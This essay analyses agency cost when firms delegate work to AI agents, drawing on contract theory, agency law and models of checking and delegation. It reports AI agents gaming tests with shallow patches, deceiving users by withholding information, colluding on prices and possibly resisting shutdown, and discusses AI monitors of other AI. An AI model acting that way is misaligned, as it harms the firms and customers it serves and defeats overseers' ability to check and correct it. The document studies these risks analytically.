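# Agency cost in delegating work to AI systems, and whether it can shrink to zero

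## Agency cost, and what changes when the agent is an AI system

Agency cost is the value that a person or organisation gives up by delegating work, and the choices that come with it, to somebody else. Economists call the party that wants the work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. Shareholders and their company's managers are the textbook example, and clients and their lawyers are another. Goshen and Squire (2017) argued for a rival theory in *Principal Costs*, but wrote that agency costs had dominated company law for forty years.

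The agent can now also be an AI system, in which a language model plans a multi-step task and carries it out with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser or code editor. For example, a firm that sells an online booking service might hand its software maintenance to such an agent. The agent reads bug reports, looks for the cause, edits the code, runs the firm's automatic tests and deploys the repaired version. The two engineers who used to do this now build new features. In one page of instructions, they essentially ask the agent to fix what customers report without breaking anything else.

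A customer reports a double charge. The agent can make a deep repair to the payment code or apply a quick patch that stops the symptom in most cases. Both pass the tests. The firm sees a closed report and passing tests, and unless an engineer reads the code, nobody at the firm knows which repair the agent made. This is hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard. The agent may also have discovered something that the firm does not learn, such as that the same fault affects refunds. This is hidden information, also called adverse selection. *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook by Laffont and Martimort (2001), starts from these two cases.

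### The three components

The standard definition of an agency relationship comes from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), a paper on company finance. It describes a contract in which one or more principals engage an agent to perform a service for them and delegate some decision-making authority to it. A script that restarts a crashed server every night makes no decisions, so it has a price and a failure rate but no agency cost. The maintenance agent can have an agency cost because it decides which repair to make.

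If both sides pursue their own advantage, Jensen and Meckling argue, there is good reason to believe that the agent will not always act in the principal's best interest. The principal therefore spends something on monitoring. The agent may spend something on bonding, meaning guarantees that it will not take certain harmful actions, or that it will compensate the principal if it does. Some gap usually remains between what the agent decides and what would have served the principal best, and the money value of that gap is the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum:

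agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

| | A human manager | An AI agent that maintains software |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring cost | Shareholders pay for audits and read reports | Engineers read the agent's changes; the firm stores and searches its logs |
| Bonding cost | The manager accepts limits on what he may sign alone and hires an outside auditor to vouch for his accounts | The firm builds a sealed test copy of its system, withholds access to payment data and keeps backups so that it can undo a change |
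| Residual loss | He buys a rival company because he likes running a bigger one | A patch hides the double charge, nobody notices for three weeks, and customers leave |

The components depend on one another. The firm could reduce the residual loss by making an engineer read every line the agent writes, but that would take up the engineer's week. A sensible firm stops when another hour of reading costs more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling therefore measure the residual loss after the principal and the agent have chosen their best levels of monitoring and bonding. They hold that it is generally impossible to ensure, at zero cost, that the agent decides as the principal would wish.

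They also sort the first two components by who pays. Their definition of monitoring covers everything the principal does to control the agent, including budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules, while bonding is what the agent spends. This doesn't work for software, which has no money. The firm or the developer pays for the sealed test copy, so on a strict reading an AI agent would never have a bonding cost. It seems more useful to sort by what the money buys, counting watching and checking as monitoring, and restrictions and guarantees as bonding, whoever pays. The total stays the same as long as nobody counts an item twice.

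### Why a conflict of goals costs nothing by itself

A small example with a human agent shows why agency cost does not measure how far apart the two parties' goals are.

Suppose the firm hires a freelance programmer to deal with the double charge. The deep repair is worth 1,000 to the firm and costs her 300 in time and trouble. The quick patch is worth 400 and costs her 100. The deep repair creates a net value of 700 and the patch 300, so the two of them together are better off with the deep repair. But if her fee is fixed, she would rather do the patch, because it saves her 200.

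Now suppose the firm can see everything the agent knows and does, and a court will enforce any agreement. The firm offers 300 for the deep repair and nothing for anything else. The fee just covers her trouble, and we assume she accepts when she breaks even, so the firm keeps 700. She still prefers the patch, but that costs the firm nothing because she wouldn't be paid for it. Economists call the outcome the parties could reach under these conditions the first best. Laffont and Martimort make the general point that when objectives differ but there is no private information, the principal can write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, and the incentive problem disappears.

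If the firm can no longer tell a deep repair from a patch, it pays the same fee for either, so the programmer patches. The firm foresees this, offers 100, and ends up with 300 instead of 700. The 400 difference is agency cost, all of it residual loss. If a reviewer can determine for 150 which repair she made, the firm does better by hiring him. It pays the programmer 300 and the reviewer 150, and keeps 550. Agency cost falls to 150, all of it monitoring. The 550 is the second best, the best result the principal can get given what it cannot observe for free.

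Enforcing the contract matters as much as observing the work. Laffont and Martimort assume a court that can penalize whoever departs from the contract, and they treat separately the case in which principal and agent both know what happened but no outsider can verify it. If the programmer and the firm both know that she patched, but no judge could tell a patch from a repair, the promise to pay only for the deep repair is worth little. They also assume that the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is why the firm in the example keeps the whole 700. With bargaining, the programmer would get a share and would still do the right work.

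People often confuse agency rent with residual loss. An agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, because the principal cannot see everything. It transfers value from the principal to the agent, whereas a residual loss destroys value or prevents it from arising.

A second job shows the difference. It is worth 320 to the firm and costs the programmer either 200 or 300, with equal probability, and only she knows which. If the firm offers 300, she always accepts, and the firm earns 20. When her cost is 200, she receives 100 more than she needed, so her rent averages 50. Together they create 70 on average, which is the first best, though the firm gets only 20 of it. If the firm offers 200, she accepts only when her cost is 200. The firm then earns 120 half the time, or 60 on average, and she earns no rent. But half the time a job worth doing is not done,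 so the total falls from 70 to 60.

The firm prefers the second offer, which loses 10 of joint value but saves the firm 50 in rent. Laffont and Martimort call this the trade-off between rent extraction and efficiency, and much of contract theory is about its details. A rent is not part of agency cost as Jensen and Meckling define it, but a principal who tries to avoid paying rents can cause a residual loss.

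### Losses without any conflict

In the opposite case, everyone shares a goal but knowledge is scattered. Economists studied this case, which they called the theory of teams, before they turned to incentives. As Laffont and Martimort recount, they assumed that all members of a firm had the same objective and studied how to get the right information to the right place. Suppose one of the booking firm's engineers knows that a large customer closes its accounts on Friday night, but the agent doesn't know this and restarts the system then. The customer is furious, even though everyone wanted the same thing.

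Lack of skill has the same effect. In *Governing AI Agents*, a law review article that applies the economics and law of agency to AI agents, Kolt (2026) argues that harm from human agents often comes from disloyalty, whereas harm from AI agents often comes from incompetence. His example is a customer-service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies when it meets an unfamiliar situation. He does not quantify either claim. As systems become more skilled, a larger share of the remaining failures should have other causes.

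Whether such honest mistakes count as agency cost depends on the definition. Jensen and Meckling derive the problem from self-interest, but they define the residual loss by the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would be best for the principal, which includes honest mistakes. TheoryHub's *agency costs*, an entry in an online catalogue of academic theories, attributes the loss to a "divergence of interests", which would exclude them. The broader definition is more practical for AI agents, because a firm that finds a botched repair pays for it whether the cause was a mistake or divergent interests, and often cannot tell at first which it was.

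The remedy still depends on the cause. Misalignment is a difference between the goals the agent acts on and the principal's goals, while error is a lack of skill or facts. Telling the agent about the Friday closing fixes the error. But if training has in effect taught the agent to get tests to pass by the shortest route, knowing about Friday changes nothing, and more skill may only help it find shorter routes.

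Incomplete instructions can lead to either error or misalignment. Kolt borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months with a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter and how it may find customers. If the agent tries to work out what the user would want and guesses wrong, that is an error. If it pursues the million and gives no weight to anything the user left out, it is misaligned even though it followed the words exactly, because it is acting on a different goal from the user's.

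Kolt cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how bad the second case can get. When an objective omits something people care about, the system will often find a solution that pushes the omitted thing to an extreme value. For example, decent business practice is harder to measure than profit, so an agent may deliver profit at its expense. Human contracts also leave out things people care about, which is why economists call them incomplete.

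Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law on agency, a human agent must interpret instructions by reasonably inferring what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask. Kolt compares this to proposals to train AI agents that remain uncertain about their principal's goals and therefore ask more often. But asking takes up staff time, and if the maintenance agent asks an engineer before every repair, the firm again needs an engineer for maintenance.

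### How an AI agent differs from a hired person

A manager brings his own goals to the job and his employer has to work around them, whereas a developer can influence an AI agent's goals through training before it starts work. In principle this addresses the source of agency cost, but the influence is imprecise. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote in 2019 that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". That fits a machine with a written objective better than a language model, whose developer trains it on examples and ratings and then has to find out what the training produced. Kolt reports limited but growing evidence that current agents pursue something like self-interest, and also reports that they can deceive users, for instance by strategically withholding information.

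In the freelance example, the whole problem arose from the 300 of effort the deep repair required of the programmer. The maintenance agent has no such burden, since the firm pays for the computing time and the agent gains no free time from a quick patch. Laziness is therefore no longer a motive, although training that rewarded passed tests can lead to the same patch. An AI agent also draws no wage, so the firm can't influence it by raising or withholding pay. The concept of agency rent is harder to apply too, because a rent requires someone who gains. The developer can gain by charging more than the service costs, but whether an AI agent can itself hold a rent is disputed.

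Nobody can sue an AI agent. Under the Restatement, a principal or agent must be a person or body that can legally hold rights and incur obligations, and software can do neither. The court in Laffont and Martimort's model could summon only the people and companies behind the system. Corporations are not natural persons either, as the legal scholar Lawrence Solum pointed out in this context more than thirty years ago, but unlike software they have assets that a court can seize.

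A developer can run copies of one trained model for any number of firms at once, which has no counterpart in human work. A flaw in a widely used model can therefore turn up at thousands of firms in the same week, whereas a careless freelancer harms only her own clients. Kolt adds that a failure in one system could spread to others that rely on it, and that agents working for competing sellers may learn to collude on prices. Copying also has a benefit, which he does not dwell on. When one firm tests a model, other firms can learn something about the same model from the results, but they can't learn much about one programmer from an interview with another.

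The maker of the agent has interests of its own. For-profit companies develop the most advanced agents, and Kolt concludes that even an agent with no self-interest does not by default show its user the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents. He mentions using a user's confidential information for personalised marketing, or to train new models that the user never asked for. In the maintenance case, an agent might keep recommending its developer's paid hosting service, and the firm would have trouble telling whether that is good advice. A freelancer on commission from a hosting company raises the same worry, but the firm can ask her about it, and she is liable if she lies.

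The available records also differ, partly in AI's favour. A developer can build an agent that automatically logs what it does. The developer also knows the system's technical design and training data, can read the intermediate reasoning steps the agent writes out, and can run experiments that nobody could run on an employee. Kolt mentions a study that deliberately built deceptive systems to see whether safety measures would work on them. For the developer, the problem of hidden action is therefore largely reduced to the effort of reading the logs. Hidden information is harder to uncover. Kolt says it is an open scientific question how to find out what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately, and he notes that the written reasoning may not match how the system actually reached its answer. A firm that rents an agent sees less than the developer does, and typically has no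 access to the training data and only limited information about safety tests.

### Who the principal is

So far the booking firm has been the only principal, but at least three parties give the agent instructions. Suppose the developer has trained the agent never to change code that handles passwords without human approval. The firm has told it to fix security faults immediately, at any hour. A user who works for one of the firm's customers files a bug report saying the login check is a nuisance and asking the agent to switch it off for his team.

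Suppose a security flaw appears in the password code at 3 a.m. An agent that waits for approval obeys the developer but leaves the firm exposed until morning, while one that fixes the flaw immediately obeys the firm but breaks the developer's rule. The user would prefer a third option. No choice is best for all three, so we cannot describe the residual loss without specifying whose loss it is.

The principal can workably be treated as whoever the agent does the work for, which in this case is the firm. The developer resembles a staffing company that sends a worker with house rules, and the user is a customer whose requests the agent should meet within the firm's limits. The night the security hole stayed open then counts toward the firm's agency cost. It could be classed as part of what the firm gives up for a restriction, since the firm may have chosen this developer because its agents do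 not work on password code unsupervised. If a private person subscribes to an AI assistant directly, the user is the principal by the same reasoning.

The law does not always give a clear answer about whom an agent acts for. Jensen and Meckling's definition allows for "one or more" principals, and common law uses the term coprincipals for people who jointly appoint an agent for the same transaction. According to the Restatement, as quoted by Kolt, it can be unclear whether someone acts for one party, acts for several, works as a subagent (an agent appointed by another agent), or merely provides a service, and the same actor may change roles during one dealing.

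Having several principals also weakens incentives. *Incentives in Common Agency*, an economic theory paper, considers an agent who divides unobservable effort among several tasks while several principals disagree about the right division. Theorists regard both the division of unobservable effort and the disagreement as major obstacles to strong incentives. Roughly, each principal rewards effort on his own task and so draws it away from the others. The paper proposes a contingent monitoring scheme that can ease both obstacles if the agent's risk aversion falls fast enough as the agent grows richer. It is unclear what that condition would mean for an agent without wealth.

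The law has some tools for human agents with several principals. An agent can obtain the consent of all of them, which Kolt considers highly impractical when a popular system has thousands or millions of users. A trustee can have a duty to deal impartially with all beneficiaries. Kolt also raises the case of a buyer and a seller who bargain through two agents that the same company built and operates, and thinks companies will have to work out how to handle such situations. He leaves open whether companies may expect their agents to serve the companies' own commercial interests to some degree.

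He also doubts that loyalty to one user is the right target. An agent that runs an online shop might practise unfair price discrimination or buy from suppliers who do great environmental damage, and its owner might be delighted. Agency cost covers only the principal's welfare, so if the agent does exactly what the owner wishes, there is no residual loss, even when other people are harmed.

### Agency law and its remedies

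Other lawyers had applied agency law to software before Kolt, but he claims that combining it with the economic theory of agency is new. He finds that the law describes the problems well. An agent must tell the principal relevant facts, deal honestly, stay within its authority, and be loyal. It can normally appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency. Each duty has an obvious application to the maintenance agent, which might well hand part of a repair to another copy of itself. The duty of loyalty is especially attractive because it means the principal doesn't have to forbid every possible abuse in advance.

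Yet these duties are hard to translate into software, and Kolt remarks that on some level the translation *is* the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. A person who already understands loyalty can learn from a legal duty what a court will expect, but an agent that lacks that understanding can't get it from the duty.

Kolt's main doubts are about the remedies. Incentive pay works by tying the agent's self-interest to the principal's, as when a manager holds shares, but an AI agent has no self-interest to tie. One could try to build some in, but Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that making a program care about its own resources would artificially create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve. Incentives also don't help when an agent fails because it lacks the ability to do the job.

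AI agents' speed, scale and skill make them hard to monitor, since humans have to check systems built to outperform them. Kolt thinks using AI agents to monitor other AI agents is promising but perilous, because the monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch. Monitoring also only finds problems, and someone still has to act on them.

Enforcement is the remedy least suited to AI agents. A principal can dismiss a human agent, fine him, or ruin his reputation. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive if a business depends on it, and Kolt considers the possibility that an agent could resist. Fines and disgrace do not deter a system that places no value on money or standing. If a developer trained an agent to value its own freedom so that the threat of losing it would deter the agent, the agent would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

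Kolt argues from the nature of the remedies and does not test his arguments on working systems. He concludes cautiously that the remedies "might not be effective". His objections to fines and reputational sanctions all concern the agent itself. They apply less to the company that built it, which has money and a reputation to lose. Kolt notes other scholars' argument that producers may be highly sensitive to reputation and could train their agents to take it into account. He recommends liability for the people and companies responsible for unsafe agents, better records of what agents do, and attention to a wider set of interests than the user's.

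The booking firm therefore has two agency relationships. One is with the software that repairs the code. The other is with the software's developer, a company that the firm can pay, sue or leave for a competitor, and that knows much more about the software than the firm does.

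## What zero agency cost means, and when delegation pays without it

Jensen and Meckling doubted that anyone could bring agency cost to zero, but "zero" can refer to the agency cost of a single task, the cost as a share of the value the work produces, or the total agency cost across everything the principal delegates. One of these can fall while another rises.

Suppose the booking firm gives its maintenance agent 1,000 repairs a year, each worth $200 to the firm, at an agency cost of $10 per repair. That is 5% of the value and $10,000 in total. The developer releases a better version, and the agency cost drops to $4 per repair. The firm starts handing over small jobs it never had the staff for, such as fixing crooked buttons and slow pages. It now delegates 10,000 jobs a year, worth $40 each on average. The agency cost per job has fallen by 60%, but agency cost as a share of value has doubled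 to 10%, and the total agency cost has quadrupled to $40,000.

The firm's yearly gain, before it pays for the agent itself, has risen from $190,000 to $360,000, so it has no reason to complain. But an insurer who covers the firm's botched repairs would look at the total, and so would the engineers who have to find time for checking.

The amount of checking needed also grows with the size of each piece of work. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers documents that an AI system has written and a reviewer can only sample. Suppose a document is equally likely to contain no false claims or two. To be 80% confident that it contains none after finding none in the sample, the reviewer has to check 5 claims if the document has 10, and 40 if it has 80. For 90% confidence, the numbers are 7 and 53. The share of claims to check hardly changes, so the number to check grows about eightfold. If an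 agent writes longer documents with the same number of errors, each document therefore takes more checking to trust.

### Exactly zero, tending to zero, and small enough

An agency cost of exactly zero means that monitoring, bonding and residual loss are all zero at once. Bringing only the residual loss to zero is easier. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the price of doing so for a job of n steps, where a model gets each step wrong with probability ε and a perfect checker makes it try again until the step is right. If fresh attempts are independent, no error survives, and the expected cost is

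n(1 + c_v) / (1 − ε)

where c_v is the price of one check relative to one attempt. With ten steps, a 10% error rate and checks at half the price of an attempt, the job costs as much as 16.7 attempts, compared with 10 for a flawless model that nobody checks. If the model becomes flawless and the checking continues, the cost only falls to 15. The last five go away when somebody decides to stop checking, and from then on the absence of errors depends entirely on the model.

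The time spent reviewing AI output sets a floor on agency cost. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measures this floor with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, in which an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. For GPT-5, a model from August 2025, reviewing alone limits the speedup to 3.6 times, because it takes about 28% of the time the expert would need to do the task himself. A more accurate model doesn't reduce that share if he still reads everything at the same speed.

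A cost tends to zero if it eventually falls below any positive amount as something else changes, so it matters what is changing. If the agency cost per task halves whenever the volume of delegated work quadruples, the cost per task tends to zero as volume grows, but the total cost doubles with each quadrupling. The claim that agency cost will vanish as agents improve also assumes something about which jobs people will give the improved agents.

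For most practical purposes, agency cost only has to be small enough, and someone has to decide how small that is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) allowed 1% of the output to be wrong in the kind of document work that regulated financial firms do, and estimated how much a person would still have to review to stay within that limit. He tested four models on six kinds of task. When the tool simply did the task, a person had to review 100% of the output, because nothing indicated which answers were doubtful. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the figure fell to 49%. Having the tool then reread its work lowered the figure to 44%, but took more than twice as long as simply doing the task.

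Ahuja set the confidence cut-off on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The remaining errors stayed under 1% in 17 of 20 configurations with stated confidence, and in 16 of 20 with the second pass. The checked output therefore sometimes missed even a target that allowed some errors, although the documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones. Tolerating those errors made it possible to skip about half of the reading.

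### A model of one check

A simple, illustrative model shows how the components trade off. Each task the agent completes is defective with probability p, whether through a mistake or misalignment. An undetected defect causes a loss of L. A check costs c and catches a share d of the defects.

Without checking, the expected cost per task is pL. With checking, the principal pays c every time and still loses (1 − d)pL on average to the defects that the check misses. A sensible principal picks the cheaper option:

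cost per task = the smaller of pL and c + (1 − d)pL

Checking pays if c is less than dpL, the loss it prevents on average. So it stops paying once p is below c/(dL).

Suppose a botched repair costs the booking firm $400, and an engineer's review costs $6 and catches 80% of botched repairs. Review then saves more than it costs if the share of repairs that are botched exceeds 6/(0.8 × 400), or about 1.9%.

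| Defect rate p | Cost without checking | Cost with checking | Cheaper choice | Botched repairs that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $80.00 | $22.00 | Check | 4% |
| 5% | $20.00 | $10.00 | Check | 1% |
| 2% | $8.00 | $7.60 | Check | 0.4% |
| 1.8% | $7.20 | $7.44 | Don't check | 1.8% |
| 1% | $4.00 | $6.80 | Don't check | 1% |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $6.08 | Don't check | 0.1% |

At a 5% defect rate, the firm checks every task and pays $10, made up of $6 in monitoring cost and $4 in residual loss. At 1%, it checks nothing and pays only the $4 in residual loss. Customers see the same number of botched repairs in both cases, even though the agent is five times as reliable at the lower rate.

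Around the threshold, customers receive more botched repairs. When the defect rate falls from 2% to 1.8%, the firm stops checking and saves 40 cents per task, and the share of botched repairs that reach customers rises from 0.4% to 1.8%. This is still an improvement overall if L includes everything a botched repair costs. But if L includes only the firm's own losses, the firm may be saving money at its customers' expense.

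The cost per task can tend to zero if pL does, or if checking becomes both free and complete. At a 5% defect rate, a free check that misses one defect in five leaves a cost of $4 per task, while a complete check that costs $6 leaves a cost of $6. A lower defect rate may not reduce pL, because L depends on the work. If the agent's defect rate halves and the firm responds by giving it jobs where a defect costs twice as much, pL stays the same. For repairs where a defect costs $4,000 instead of $400, the defect rate above which checking is worthwhile drops from 1.9% to 0.19%. An agent with a 1% defect rate then needs every task checked, and the cost is $14 per task.

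This assumes the firm knows p. If it believes the rate is 1% when it is really 5%, it skips the check and pays $20 instead of $10. If it believes the rate is 5% when it is really 1%, it checks needlessly and pays $6.80 instead of $4. Trusting too much is the more expensive mistake here, and is also harder to discover, because a firm that has stopped checking no longer collects the data that would reveal it.

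### More than one level of checking

Real firms can choose how thoroughly to check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a similar rule for choosing among several levels of checking, in a pipeline where each stage may receive corrupted input from a faulty tool. Another level is worth adding if its extra cost is no more than the loss from an error, times the chance that there is an error it could catch, times the extra share of such errors it would catch. Suppose the booking firm could also have a senior engineer read every repair, for another $10 per repair, which would catch 95% of defects instead of 80%. By the same reasoning, the extra reading would pay only if more than about 17% of the agent's repairs were defective.

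The rule covers only errors that a check can catch. In that pipeline, checking a stage's input doesn't catch the mistakes the stage then makes, so even a perfect check has limited value when those are most of the errors. Similarly, a code review can't prevent later mistakes in deploying the code.

A bigger complication arises when each output becomes the next input. Suppose every step has a 1% chance of introducing a fresh error and passes on any error it received. If nobody checks, every output will eventually be corrupt. If each step includes a check that catches 80% of inherited errors, the corrupted share settles at about 1.2%, by the formula in *Verification Allocation*. The booking firm was right not to check isolated repairs with a 1% defect rate, but the same decision could ruin the code base if repairs built on earlier repairs.

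Lijo lets the reviewer choose how many minutes to spend checking a draft. Finding a defect takes a random amount of time, averaging 5 minutes. A defect takes 10 minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and wastes 600 minutes if he doesn't. Checking is worthwhile if more than 5/(600 − 10) of drafts, or about 0.85%, are defective. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the defect rate, so an agent with a tenth of the defects reduces it by about 11.5 minutes per draft.

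When a reviewer knows the true defect rate and checks optimally, defects escape at a rate of 0.85% whether 2% or 20% of drafts are defective, because he uses the time a better agent saves him for something else. Better agents therefore speed up the work without reducing escaped defects, until they are good enough that nobody needs to check. Faster checking does reduce escaped defects. If a defect takes half as long to find, the threshold and the escape rate both halve, and the reviewer also finishes sooner unless the agent's defect rate is already close to the threshold. The exact result depends on defects turning up at a steady rate during the search. With other search patterns, the escape rate drifts as the agent improves.

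Lijo also calculates the time lost by misjudging an agent's reliability. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of clock time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only 7 minutes.

He then tested this on an AI reviewer, which checked short briefs with nine figures each against company filings. The reviewer checked more when he told it that the drafter made more errors, but it switched from checking almost nothing to almost everything near the break-even point implied by the costs in its instructions. That fits the simple one-check model better than his own graded one. When he told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs,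 compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used a single model and stated the costs explicitly, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers, who have to guess their costs.

### Comparing the agent with the alternative

Delegation can pay even when the agency cost is above zero, because the firm's alternative is to have its engineers do the repairs, which costs wages and also produces some defects. If the agent frees $60 of an engineer's time per repair, an agency cost of $10 is worth accepting, and eliminating it would save at most another $10.

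Lijo suggests stating such comparisons as a break-even price. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks than people would, it saves 600 minutes for each extra defect. The tool is worth using if cleaning up a defect costs less than those 600 minutes are worth. A firm that knows roughly what its defects cost can decide without settling whether the tool is reliable in an absolute sense.

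Delegation can also be worthwhile because the agent knows more than the principal. In a numerical example from *Confidence and Organizations* (2026), an economic model of delegation to people, the principal's expected payoff is −17.89 if she delegates to a biased agent and −25 if she decides herself. The agent has to be confident enough to act on his private information, because otherwise the principal gets his bias without the benefit of what he knows. In some cases she does well to delegate even to an extremely overconfident agent. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) models agents who must gather information at their own expense. The principal can gain from a more uncertain agent because he will investigate more before he acts, so an agent who differs from her can serve her better than a copy of herself would.

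In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) apply these considerations to AI. They argue that whether a system is aligned enough to be worth delegating to also depends on the accuracy of its beliefs and on its reach, meaning the range of actions and problems open to it. People hire financial advisers who know more about investing, for example, even though they would rather not pay the fees. The economic models that Herrmann and colleagues build on usually assume that the principal knows how biased the agent is. They drop this assumption because nobody knows how biased an AI system is.

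### Why delegating everything requires so much

They begin with an agent that shares the principal's goals and differs only in its beliefs. When would the principal be willing to hand over any decision whatever, before she knows what it will be? The answer comes from Dorst, Levinstein, Salow and colleagues (2021), in *Deference done better*, and is a condition called total trust. Whenever the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity X to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t as well. In symbols, with π for the principal's beliefs and E for the agent's expectation:

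E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

An example adapted from Herrmann and colleagues shows how the booking firm can benefit from total trust. The firm thinks a fault is equally likely to be in the payment code or the database. It gains 1 by repairing the right one and loses 1 by repairing the wrong one, so it can expect to gain 0 by choosing on its own. The agent assigns 80% probability to the payment code when the fault is there, and 90% to the database when the fault is there. The agent is never certain, but it always considers the true location more likely, so the firm can expect to gain 1 by letting it choose.

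However, total trust has to hold for every quantity, including ones the agent knows nothing about. Herrmann and colleagues consider such trust rare in practice.

Next they let the goals differ too. Their Theorem 3.4 concerns a principal who prefers delegation in every decision problem. It involves a thought experiment in which she finds out exactly what the agent believes and wants in its current situation. The theorem states that she can prefer to delegate every problem if and only if the following holds for any two acts a and b, in every situation: if she would prefer a to b after finding this out, the agent prefers a to b as well. With u for her utility, V for the agent's, and [ω] for what she has found out about the agent in situation ω:

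if E_π(u(a) | [ω]) > E_π(u(b) | [ω]), then E_ω(V_ω(a)) > E_ω(V_ω(b))

The proof constructs a problem that the principal should not delegate. Suppose that in one situation the agent would apply the quick patch, while the firm, knowing everything about the agent's beliefs and goals, would want the deep repair. The problem is to choose between two standing policies that differ only in this situation, where the first makes the deep repair and the second applies the patch. The agent would pick the second policy, but the firm would do better with the first, so the firm can't rationally delegate every problem.

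For this to work, somebody must be able to combine any two acts into such a policy, and the agent must be certain of its own beliefs and goals. The agent must also sometimes choose either way when it is indifferent, and the principal must rank at least two outcomes differently. The theorem assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. Herrmann and colleagues argue that opaque systems with inconsistent preferences would only make matters harder, which is plausible, but the theorem does not cover such systems.

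The theorem allows the principal and the agent to disagree beforehand. The agent may know much more than she does, as long as she would adopt its ranking of the acts once she learned its beliefs. Its choices would then be best by her own standards, given everything its beliefs reveal. So willingness to delegate everything is roughly equivalent to a residual loss of exactly zero, measured against what she would have chosen if she had known the agent's beliefs.

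This is also why a single disagreement violates the condition, even one about the colour of a button that arises once in ten years and costs a cent. In that case the theorem rules out universal delegation, but it does not show how much the principal would lose by delegating everything anyway.

### Why particular kinds of work are different

A firm that hires an agent for software maintenance will never face most of the decision problems in the theorem. It needs to do better on average over the problems that are likely to come up, and disagreements about other problems do not harm it.

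Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with bets on rain. The principal considers rain 50% likely, and the agent will put it at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is far too timid, so she would take 60% to mean certain rain and 40% to mean certain sunshine. Somebody will offer a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. At any price, she expects to do at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding on her own 50% estimate. But if the price is 90 cents and the agent's estimate is 60%, the agent will refuse a bet that she would want to take if she knew its estimate. She should delegate despite this disagreement. They disagree only about beliefs, though, so the example doesn't show that delegation can be worthwhile when the agent has different goals.

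The "noisy expert" case does involve goals. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. Bob can look into another box first, which rules out one of the three values. But if he opens Alice's box, he receives either 4 more than she does or 3 less, and she doesn't know which.

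| What Bob sees in the other box | Average of the two remaining values | A loyal Bob | Bob with 4 extra | Bob with 3 less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | Opens | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| 8 | −1 | Leaves it shut | Opens | Leaves it shut |
| Alice's expected payoff | | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.83 |

A loyal Bob would raise Alice's expected payoff from 2 to 28/12, or about 2.33, because he avoids the box when the remaining values are −5 and 3. The actual Bob is equally likely to be either of the other two Bobs, which gives her 23/12, or about 1.92. His knowledge adds 4/12 to her expected payoff, but his misalignment reduces it by 5/12, so she should open the box herself, though she gains only 1/12 by doing so.

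The margin in the original is much wider, apparently because of an addition error. Herrmann and colleagues score each party by losses minus gains, so lower is better, and count a correct refusal as a gain. The eight gains listed for Bob in their appendix table add up to 43/12, but they print a total of 32/12, which leaves out two of them. With the full sum, Bob's score improves from −0.92 to −1.83, so Alice still does better at −2, but only narrowly. The version that Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) published under the same title contains the same printed total.

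The table also shows that misalignment doesn't reduce Alice's payoff unless it changes one of Bob's choices. If Bob received 0.9 extra instead of 4, or 1.4 less instead of 3, he would open the box in the same cases as a loyal Bob. His goals would still differ from Alice's, but she would get the full 2.33. How much misalignment she can tolerate without losing anything depends on how close the decisions are, which depends on the boxes as much as on Bob.

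In another of their cases the agent is worth having despite costly misalignment. The box now contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars. The average is −$12.50, so on her own Alice leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob again sees one value that the box doesn't contain. He values money by its square root, so losing $400 counts as −20 and gaining $225 as 15. A loyal agent would open the box only after seeing the −400 elsewhere, and would earn Alice $29.17 on average. Bob also opens it after seeing the 25, which is a mistake by her standards and lowers her average to $22.92. The residual loss is $6.25, but she still does better than she would without him.

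When Herrmann and colleagues add a fixed fee of $50 for Bob, hiring him loses Alice money, because he costs more than twice what he earns her. They nonetheless conclude that she should hire him. Even in their appendix table, which deducts the fee only when Bob opens the box, she loses about $2 on average by delegating. Contrary to their claim, Bob's risk aversion doesn't shield her from the $400 loss. Taking square roots shrinks that loss more than the smaller gains, so he accepts a gamble that a loyal agent would refuse.

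The third factor, reach, can outweigh the others. Suppose Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two more, neither of which can lose money. They share the same goals, beliefs and rule for opening boxes, which earns her 0.67 per box on average and him 1.90. She could pay him any amount less than 1.23 per box and still come out ahead. Herrmann and colleagues consider an extreme case in which Bob is trying to harm Alice. She should still delegate to him if his worst option is better for her than the best of her own.

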